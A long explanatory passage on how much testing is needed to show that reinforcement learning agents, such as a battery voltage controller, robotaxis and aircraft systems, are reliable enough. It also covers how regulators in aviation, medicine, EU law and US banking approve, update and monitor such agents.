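Suppose the agent fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the company needs a test so long that an agent with a rate of p would pass it at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

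The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

For the voltage agent, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 decisions means about one violation a year. To show that the rate is lower, the company needs about 300,000 decisions without a violation, which would take 2.85 years on one network.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true violation rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of making 300,000 decisions without a violation. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, it must average no more than one violation in 27 years. After a single violation, the company needs about 474,000 decisions in total, or 4.5 years of them, to support the same claim. It must also fix the length of the test in advance, because if it restarts the count after every violation, even a bad agent will eventually pass.

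The test also provides little evidence about disasters. The tolerable chance of a fire or serious injury, given in an earlier section, is about one in 100 million per decision. Showing directly that the agent meets this limit would take 300 million decisions, or about 2,850 years.

### When the trials are not independent

The rule applies to independent trials, but voltage violations come in clusters. Each of the ten afternoons with violations had 36 of them, all with the same cause, so a day is a better unit than a five-minute interval. A test of 2.85 years, or 1,041 days, without a violation supports the claim that fewer than 0.29 per cent of days include one. That limit is about one day a year, and such a day could include 36 violations.

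The season of the test also matters. A test of the same policy from June to the end of February would miss the bright spring days and could produce 78,624 decisions without a violation. The rule would then give a violation rate below 1 in 26,000, although the rate over a full year is 1 in 292.

Running the agent on 100 networks at once would produce 300,000 decisions in just over ten days. But all 100 networks would have much the same weather, so this test would be even less informative about spring than the nine-month one.

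### One failure in a billion flight hours

For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is around one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need about 342 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines whether engineers could avoid such long tests. One idea is to repair each fault as it appears and predict the final failure rate from the improvement so far. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if this trend continued perfectly, the engineers would have to find and remove 23 faults to reach their target, and finding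 the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. If two agents each failed once in 100,000 decisions, independently, they would fail together once in 10 billion decisions. But Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. Two voltage agents trained in the same simulator would probably share its errors about the cables.

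Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion in 1993 by a different route. Suppose a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s clean hours is

t ÷ (t + s)

Judged by testing alone, a controller that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of completing the next 1,000 without one. A tester who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

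The voltage agent is easier to test than an autopilot because it makes so few decisions. At a hundredth of a second per decision, a simulator could run 300,000 decisions in 50 minutes. Even testing to a target of one failure in a billion hours would take 36 billion decisions, or about six weeks on 100 computers. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very low failure rates in a slow system if they can run it much faster than normal. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all.

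However, this would measure the failure rate only on the simulated network. Even 36 billion decisions without a failure would not reveal an error in the simulator's cable data.

### Driving deaths and the 275 million miles

Road testing offers no such shortcut, and Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the RAND figures in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The number of miles without a death needed to show a lower rate is therefore

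3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Stricter comparisons could take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are so much more common that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal.

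This is a sensible way to get evidence early, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's. A car could have few minor collisions and still make a rare, severe mistake. Uber's fatal crash and Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian are reasons to check the assumption.

### What Waymo's mileage establishes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports on its *Safety Impact* page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that RAND calculated. The same statistical reasoning applies however a developer produced the software, so Waymo's record helps show what testing can establish about any agent.

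The company compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95 per cent fewer |
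| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96 per cent fewer |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93 per cent fewer |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86 per cent fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48 per cent fewer |
| Airbag deployment, head-on | 9 | 13 | Not statistically significant |

These figures extend the results of two peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported ones, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second covered 56.7 million miles and analysed 11 types of crash separately. Waymo's summary of that study gives reductions in injury crashes of 96 per cent at intersections, 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent for cyclists, all close to the latest figures.

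An independent analysis is consistent with this. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of Waymo's crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 75 per cent below).

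After 50 million miles, though, it was still unclear how the rates of rarer types of crash compared with those of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from about a third of that rate to almost four times it. The reduction also varied by city, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco.

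Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver is a weak benchmark, because the average includes old cars and distracted drivers. An insurance study that Waymo cites found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent car models. This comparison excludes old cars but still includes distracted drivers, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare itself with sober, attentive ones.

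Empty cars also lower the injury count, since nobody inside can get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had no occupants, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California are driven without a passenger. But empty cars can't explain most of the improvement, because airbags deploy in them too, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 per cent.

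Deaths remain too rare to judge. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). If that were the only death in the whole 271.3 million miles, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate would be

4.74 ÷ 271.3 million = 1.75 per 100 million miles

This is above RAND's human benchmark of 1.09. But the comparison depends on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found about 2.2 drivers involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on the streets they studied, and with one death Waymo would be below that rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

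It says the same of freeways, which its comparison leaves out. The company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how the cars handle construction sites.

### Choosing harder tests

Most miles and most days are uneventful, so a company can shorten a test by concentrating on conditions in which the agent is likely to fail. Suppose the voltage company wants to show that fewer than 1 day in 1,000 includes a violation. Testing on ordinary days would take 3,000 days. If the engineers believe that violations can happen only on clear spring days with low demand, which make up 3 per cent of the year, they can use

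overall rate = 0.03 × rate on risky days + 0.97 × rate on other days

With the second term at zero, the rate on risky days only has to be below 1 in 30. Showing this takes 90 clean tests instead of 3,000, and the engineers can create the risky conditions in a simulator or on a test site.

The saving depends on both beliefs. If 9 per cent of days are risky, the same 90 tests support only a looser limit of about 3 days in 1,000. And if a sensor fault in cold weather causes violations on 1 in 500 of the other days, the agent exceeds the limit even without failing on a spring day.

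Importance sampling is a more general method. It tests the agent in dangerous conditions more often than they occur naturally and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If the test includes a kind of day 30 times as often as it occurs in ordinary use, each failure on such a day counts as one-thirtieth of a failure. The weights therefore require an estimate of how often each condition occurs in ordinary use. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) argues that the accuracy of such estimates is difficult to justify.

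Their alternative is to map the conditions under which an agent is safe. They tested this on simulated walking robots, several with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The software picks a random starting condition, such as a walking speed and a sudden new target speed, and runs the robot for up to ten seconds. If the robot falls, the software removes that condition and the ones that led to it from the map, and restarts its count of runs without a fall. It stops after 342 such runs in a row, enough for 99.9 per cent confidence that the robot falls from fewer than 2 per cent of the remaining conditions. For one humanoid robot, this took about 619 runs on average.

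The results show why engineers cannot test a few points and assume that the agent is safe between them. One robot withstood a forward push combined with a push from the left in 100 trials, but fell in five of ten trials when the same sideways push came from the right. Another coped with slow and very rapid changes in its target speed, but fell at the rates in between.

A 2 per cent limit is still far from what a regulator would want. At the same confidence, showing a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 690,000 clean runs, or 80 days of continuous simulated walking. The number of conditions to cover also grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe them. And because the software samples the map evenly, 2 per cent of conditions on the map may be a much larger or smaller share of the conditions that occur in real use.

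Scenario tests are better at rejecting an unsafe agent. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. Autoware showed only 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe situations. At that crash rate, a system has only a 5 per cent chance of driving 1,000 ordinary miles without a crash, so even a plain road test would have exposed the danger quickly.

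### What retraining does to the evidence

All these calculations apply to one frozen policy. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so an update that fixes the agent's behavior on spring afternoons may also change what it does on a December evening. Unless the company can show that evidence about the old policy also applies to the new one, it has to start counting clean decisions from zero again.

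If the company retrains every month, each policy makes only 8,760 decisions. A month without violations shows that the violation rate is below 1 in 2,920, which would still allow 36 violations a year. Operating for more years won't improve that figure for any single policy.

Repeated retraining also gives bad policies more chances to pass. Suppose a company tests 20 retrained versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit and a 5 per cent chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 64 per cent. If the company reports only that version's test, the result will appear to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below the limit.

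The company can keep some of the old evidence by comparing the two policies on the recorded days. If the new policy would have made the same choice at all 288 decisions of a clean day, the network would have behaved identically, so that day also counts as clean for the new policy. The company can treat any day on which the policies differ as a possible failure. If they differ on one of the 1,041 days in the test, the upper limit on days with a violation rises from 0.29 to 0.46 per cent. But if they differ at a random one in 1,000 decisions, about 260 days contain a difference and the old test is almost useless. The comparison is invalid if the company used the same days to retrain the agent.

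Another argument relies on the process that produces the policies. Twelve months without a violation, with a different policy each month, show that the policies' average violation rate is below about 1 in 35,000. This is evidence about the thirteenth policy only if the company trains and checks it in the same way, and even then the average could be low although one policy is bad.

Waymo's record is evidence of this kind, because its 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo says it separately assesses whether each new version is safe enough before releasing it, then uses the crash record to check that process. Teoh and colleagues note that their 68 per cent reduction is similar to the 64 and 55 per cent found in earlier studies, which suggests that the company has maintained its safety through years of updates. They warn that the result may not apply to new locations.

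Whatever approval the law requires for an update, a company has better grounds for reusing old evidence about a shield, because retraining the agent does not change the shield. The company would still have to check whether the new policy exposes the shield to conditions that did not arise under the old one. If the old policy never charged a battery above 90 per cent, even three years without an incident would not show how well the shield works when the battery is nearly full.

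## Getting a regulator's permission to train, deploy and update

A company that wants to use a reinforcement learning agent in a regulated industry may need a regulator's permission to experiment on the live system, to release a frozen policy, and to update that policy later or let it keep learning. It can still apply without a safety guarantee, but it has to support its application in other ways, such as longer tests, closer supervision or tighter limits on what the agent may do.

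### Experimenting on customers, patients and aircraft

The British voltage regulations leave the choice of controller to the company, but a sister company in the EU that wanted to use the same agent would also have to consider the AI Act, which classes safety components in electricity supply as high-risk systems. The company would first have to decide whether its agent is a safety component. Under the Act's preamble, such components protect people or infrastructure but are not necessary for the system to function. A network needs some form of voltage control, so the agent may not qualify.

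The company may test a high-risk agent on the real network before release. Under the Act's 2024 text, the company must send a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it explains why. Qualified people must supervise the test, participants must give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions.

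In six months the agent would make about 52,600 decisions. That is four times as many as it made at each of the two cooling plants, but only 5 per cent of the million assumed for an agent that gets less help from engineers. The time limit therefore favours companies that do most of the work before the live trial.

The condition about reversing decisions is harder to meet. An engineer can overrule the next battery setting but cannot undo 15 minutes at 256 volts, and cannot empty a full battery at noon without raising the voltage further. A company with a shield can argue that the shield blocks the morning charging that causes the problem. Without one, the company would have to have an engineer watch the batteries all morning or run the trial in winter, when it would learn little about sunny days.

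It is also unclear whether learning by trial and error counts as real-world testing, which the Act defines as a temporary way to gather data and check that a system complies. The Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes expressly mention training. In a sandbox, a company develops a system under an authority's supervision and follows an agreed plan. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for any damage.

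In the United States, a company needs an investigational device exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before an agent can experiment with a risky medical treatment. The exemption allows an unapproved device to be used in a clinical study. An ethics board must also approve the study, and patients normally have to consent. Unlike the toothbrushing trial, where both actions were low-risk, an insulin trial would require its sponsor to justify every dose the agent might try. A proven limit on low blood glucose would provide much of that justification. Without one, a doctor would probably have to approve each dose, as in the Shanghai project. This would add staff costs and limit how much the agent could explore.

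*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regards experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as suitable places to gain early experience with AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a milder step, "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of a draft that EASA published in June 2026.

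A shadow trial, in which the voltage agent only recorded the settings it would have chosen, would cause no violations. But the old controller would still determine how full the batteries were at noon, so the trial could not show what happens after the agent has spent a morning charging them. It would mainly test whether the agent can handle real sensors and respond sensibly to situations the old controller has created.

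### Releasing a frozen policy in aviation

Engineers who write ordinary aircraft software trace the code to written requirements and test until they have exercised all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain that this fails for neural networks because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage while revealing almost nothing.

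EASA is writing rules to fill this gap. Its first proposal, published on 10 November 2025, covers AI that assists people or works with them. The proposal deals with supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

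EASA first included reinforcement learning in its guidance in the draft concept paper of 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) announced that the draft also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be at a distance or absent. The consultation ran until 12 August. The draft isn't binding, so an applicant can use it to see what EASA is likely to ask but cannot rely on it as an approved way to comply.

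According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft requires an applicant to first state the conditions in which the system will operate, then show that the training data or scenarios represent those conditions and that the system performs well in situations it did not encounter in training. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and asks the applicant to keep the uncertainty bounded and manageable. If no human continuously monitors an automated system, either a person must be ready to respond to alerts or a separate oversight system must monitor it.

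For the voltage agent, the stated conditions might include every level of sunshine, demand and battery charge that the network can reach. The company would then have to show that training had covered the dangerous combinations. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because the agent's own choices determine much of what it experiences. An agent that learned early in training to keep the batteries half empty would have little experience with full ones if a sensor fault later led it to fill them.

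In its guidance, EASA also asks for quantified bounds on how well a model performs in new situations, and for evidence that it stays stable in rare ones. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. It points to formal verification, in which software proves that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range. Reluplex, a formal verification tool, proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such a proof can replace many tests, but only for properties that someone has specified.

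### How critical the system may be

Aviation regulators grade components by how much harm a failure could do, from level A for catastrophic failures to level D for minor ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would at first accept machine learning only in components graded below level B, and only if the developer trained it offline by supervised learning. That position predates the June draft, which covers more techniques but is still guidance under consultation.

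The FAA has started with individual projects, including a Collins Aerospace function that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show it was safe. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice, but the network still had to meet the same standard as conventional software at that level. Its approval is weak evidence of how the FAA would treat an agent that moved the controls itself.

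The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, and its initial approvals are for learned AI. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could in principle qualify if the developer froze its policy, but not if the agent kept exploring in flight.

European and American standards bodies are preparing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first version will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, give the end of that year as the publication date. A company that plans its application around the standard should allow for further delay.

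A shield could help such a company, but it does not automatically reduce the work. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA does not treat a machine-learning component more leniently just because it is part of a larger system. In the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, the company would have to show that the shield catches the agent's errors and that the same fault cannot disable both. It could not show this if the shield and the agent read the same faulty sensor.

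### Building a safety case for an agent

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a six-stage method for building one. The method adapts an earlier one for supervised learning, and the paper demonstrates it on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

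1. **Scope.** The team describes the vehicle and its surroundings and sets the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out on at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle on no more than 10 per cent of missions.
2. **Requirements for the agent.** The team translates the vehicle's requirements into requirements for the agent. Here they are the same, because the agent has full control.
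3. **Data.** An agent produces its own data as it learns, so the team writes plans for training and testing instead of collecting a dataset. A separate group writes a verification plan and keeps it from the developers.
4. **Learning.** The developers choose the reward, train the agent, record their decisions and run their own tests.
5. **Verification.** The separate group tests ordinary missions and then deliberately difficult ones. It also builds a simplified probability model of the vehicle from 5,000 runs and uses software to check the requirements on that model.
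6. **Deployment.** The team tests the agent inside the complete system and logs the sequences of actions that lead to failures.

The vehicle passed the developers' tests and the ordinary verification tests, but it failed when the verifiers started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| Test | Missions completed (at least 60 per cent) | Average steps in unsafe zones (limit 20) | Collisions (at most 10 per cent) |
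|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random missions | 60.2 per cent | 15.9 | 7.6 per cent |
| Verifiers' 500 random missions | 60.8 per cent | 15.5 | 5.4 per cent |
| Probability model | 60.4 per cent | 17.5 | 5.8 per cent |
| Verifiers' 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6 per cent | 23.5 | 7.6 per cent |

Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the data stage, and the vehicle is never deployed. The developers did not know about the difficult starting positions, so they could not train the agent specially for them. If a company lets its own developers choose all the tests, they can train the agent specially for those tests.

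The example also has two weaknesses that a regulator should notice. The requirement on unsafe zones appears to limit each mission, but the tests compare that limit with an average across missions. Many missions could go far above 20 steps while the average stayed at 15.9, just as the voltage policy met its yearly average despite ten unlawful afternoons. The success rate also passes by a very small margin. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 per cent would score 60.2 per cent or better on 1,000 missions more than a fifth of the time.

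Two formulas in the paper are the wrong way round. With the paper's labels, the properties for the checking software would require the vehicle to collide on at least 60 per cent of missions and reach the goal on at most 10 per cent. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so it would reward the agent for collisions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the errors are probably in the text and not in the software. But an agent trained on the printed reward would learn to collide, so in a real safety case an assessor would have to compare the formulas with the code.

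For the voltage agent, the first stage would require the voltage to stay within the legal limit in every interval, not just on average. The data stage would cover the simulator's cable data. The verifiers might start the agent at 11 o'clock on a clear May morning with the batteries almost full, or give it a sensor that reads 2 volts low. If the company had a proved shield, the verifiers could concentrate on the shield's assumptions. Without one, they would have to search the agent's whole range of behaviour for dangerous combinations and could never be sure they had found the worst.

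Developers have begun to keep the records required for the training stages. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* documents an agent that gives simulated aircraft new headings and altitudes in British airspace. It lists the agent's measurements, its permitted actions and the aims of its reward, which include keeping aircraft apart and avoiding excessive commands. The simulator's predictions draw on data from more than 20 million flights. An assessor can check such records for gaps, such as a rare emergency absent from those flights.

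### Agreeing on updates in advance

Under the ordinary American rules, a significant change to an approved medical device needs a new application to the FDA. That suits a pump whose design changes every few years, but an agent that its developer retrains every month would be out of date before the FDA finished reviewing it.

The FDA lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a device when it first applies, in a predetermined change control plan. For example, an American company selling an agent that recommends insulin doses in hospitals could use the plan to describe later updates to the agent. The final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to AI-enabled devices on all three of the FDA's main routes to market. An earlier issue, published under the same title in 2024, sets out the plan's three parts in detail.

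The company first describes the changes it intends to make. For example, it might plan to retrain the policy every three months on new records while keeping the inputs, patient group and maximum dose the same.

The company then writes a protocol for making the planned changes. The protocol covers how the company will collect and separate its data, how it will retrain the policy, what results a new version must achieve, and how the update will reach hospitals. For example, the company might promise to reject any version that raises the predicted time patients spend with low glucose. The protocol must connect each planned change to the method for checking it.

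In the last part, the company assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. A new policy might improve average glucose but do worse for patients with kidney disease, so the company might promise to report results for that group separately.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After approval, the company doesn't need a new application to install updates that follow the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes will still need a new application. For instance, the insulin company would probably have to apply again if it wanted to treat children.

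A plan of this kind is harder to write for a treatment agent than for software that reads scans. A developer can test a new scan reader on old images whose correct diagnosis is known, but checking a policy that recommends new doses requires off-policy evaluation, a simulator or a new trial, each with the weaknesses described earlier. Keeping a fixed limiter outside the policy would reduce the work because much of the evidence about the limiter, as with a shield, can carry over from one version of the policy to the next.

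### Whether an agent may keep learning after release

The FDA's guidance allows for both automatic and manual updates, so continued learning is possible in principle, though it fits the guidance best when done in batches. The insulin agent could collect data for three months, retrain on a separate computer, and replace the old policy only after passing the agreed tests. If its weights changed after every patient, no one could test the new version before the next patient received its advice.

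An agent that explores, sometimes giving a less promising dose to learn from the result, is experimenting on the patient. A plan for software updates doesn't replace patients' consent to an experiment, so the company would probably need permission for a clinical study as well. The company could avoid this by having the agent learn only from the ordinary variation in doctors' decisions, but the agent would then learn more slowly.

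The AI Act has a similar arrangement. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. However, if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. For the electricity uses on the Act's list, the provider carries out the assessment itself. This saves the cost of an external reviewer, but the provider has to defend its own judgement if the authority investigates later.

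To use this exception, the voltage company would have to write down how far its agent may change. For example, it could state that retraining may alter battery settings by up to 10 per cent from the approved policy, and that no new version may go live before it has passed the same simulated spring days. "The agent will continue to improve" would be too vague. Larger changes would require a new assessment, even if they might be improvements.

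The Act also requires providers to deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning, where biased outputs influence the data the system later receives. The voltage agent could easily create such a loop. If it wrongly learned that charging after two o'clock was harmful, it would stop charging then and collect no more evidence that might correct the mistake. To avoid this, the company could have the old controller make a small share of the decisions, which would also let it compare the two.

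These duties start on the postponed dates of December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products. Under the Act's transitional rule, a system already in service before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A company might be tempted to release early and then avoid improving the system, which would be a poor plan for an agent because the network around it will change even if its policy doesn't.

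EASA has to take account of the AI Act's high-risk requirements in aviation rules, but the Act does not apply them to aircraft directly. Taking account of them is one purpose of the November 2025 proposal, according to EASA's page on it.

### What American banks have to decide for themselves

On 17 April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change for three agencies in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers testing, independent checks, monitoring and responsibility for models, including those a bank buys from others. It excludes generative and "agentic" AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but the bulletin does not define "agentic".

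A bank with a reinforcement learning agent therefore has to classify it. For example, a bank could reasonably classify an agent that splits a large share order into smaller ones to reduce trading costs either way. The agent uses a complex statistical method to estimate the value of each possible order, which fits the guidance's definition of a model, but it also places the orders itself, which many people would call agentic.

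The classification matters less because the guidance isn't enforceable even for ordinary models. The agencies say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, so the bank decides who may approve a live experiment, how much testing a release requires and whether a retrained policy counts as a new model. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI, which could lead to more specific advice.

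Binding law still applies in the meantime. The SEC fined Knight Capital under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges, whatever software produced them. The bank would be sensible to apply the model guidance to its agent anyway. If the agent caused a large loss, records of independent testing would be a better defence than arguing about whether the agent counts as "agentic".

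### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of complying for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. The provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value in total. The user would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

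These figures depend heavily on how much supervision a system needs. If an engineer costs €50 an hour, €8,000 pays for 160 hours a year, or about 26 minutes a day. That might be enough to review the voltage agent's log and respond to alarms. Continuous supervision would take 8,760 hours a year and cost €438,000. A company with a reliable shield could make a good case for the cheaper option, so a safety guarantee may reduce staff costs more than paperwork costs.

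The estimate also describes an average system that its provider can assess without a long live trial. An agent that needs several seasons of live testing will cost more, so the Commission's percentages should not be applied to it.

The FDA's standard fee for a 510(k), the most common type of medical device application, was $24,335 in the 2025 fiscal year. If every monthly update needed its own application, a company would pay about $292,000 a year in fees. An approved change plan would avoid most of those fees, along with the much larger cost of preparing 12 applications, but the company would still have to retest every version.

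In aviation, Bezzecchi and colleagues warn of "dramatically increased costs" if European and American regulators require different evidence for the same system, but they give no figures. They work for manufacturers that would pay those costs, so they have a reason to stress the problem but are also well placed to know about it.

### Delaying a good agent or releasing a bad one

Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that duplicated approvals could make machine learning uneconomic and so prevent safety improvements, such as helicopters that better detect obstacles or find casualties. A regulator that counts only the accidents caused by new systems will miss the people a delayed system would have saved. EASA's June draft partly addresses this objection. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that clearly makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance requirement one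 level lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, puts more weight on the risk. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes its view that "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can understand or follow, are unsuitable, and that calling a system AI does not justify less control over it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) agreed at least that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and added that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough.

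The voltage example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a regulator requires a one-year review that catches every bad agent. A good agent causes no more violations than the present controller and saves $1 million a year, so the review costs the company $1 million in lost savings. A bad agent, like the one in the earlier example, costs the company $1.6 million a year after its savings. If p is the share of agents that are bad, and a bad one would otherwise run for y years before anybody stopped it, the review breaks even when

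p × $1.6 million × y = (1 − p) × $1 million

If the company would notice a bad agent after one year anyway, the review is worthwhile only when more than 38 per cent of agents are bad. If a bad agent would run for five years, the threshold falls to 11 per cent. A long review is therefore easier to justify where violations are hard to see. The voltage company could shorten the detection time, y, by installing meters at the end of every street, which would give it a fair argument for quicker approval.

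A safety guarantee lowers p. If engineers have proved a shield correct and checked its assumptions on the real network, fewer bad agents will reach the regulator, and a year-long review of each agent is harder to justify. Without a guarantee or good monitoring, nobody knows p and bad agents run for longer, so the case for a long review is much stronger.

The same calculation supports the manufacturers' complaint about duplication. If an American review has already caught nearly all the bad agents, a European review of the same evidence will catch few more but delay the good ones just as long. A second review is more useful if it tests something new, such as how the agent behaves in weather or traffic that the American tests did not include.

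## Limits and failures once the agent is in use

A company that can quickly detect a bad agent needs less review before release, but counting violations is a slow way to detect one. If an agent went from one day with a violation per year to three, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of three months without any. The company therefore has to watch for earlier signs and set limits that work even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

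### When the network changes around a frozen policy

A frozen policy doesn't adapt as customers buy solar panels and electric cars and the batteries lose capacity with age. Suppose a street's daily peak voltage on clear days averages 251 volts in the voltage agent's first spring and 251.8 in its second. No day in either year exceeds the legal limit of 253, but if the average keeps rising by 0.8 volts a year, it will reach the limit in another year and a half, and the sunniest days will exceed it sooner. The company can foresee this only if it records how close the voltage comes to the limit each day.

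Two other early signs are a shield that replaces more of the agent's settings than it used to and readings outside the range covered in training. In either case, the company can return control to the old controller until it has retrained and retested the policy.

An alarm on every unusual reading would be useless. Suppose the agent takes 50 measurements at each of its 288 daily decisions, and the software raises an alarm whenever one is more than three standard deviations from its average. If the readings follow a bell curve, that happens 0.27 per cent of the time:

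50 × 288 × 0.0027 ≈ 39 false alarms a day

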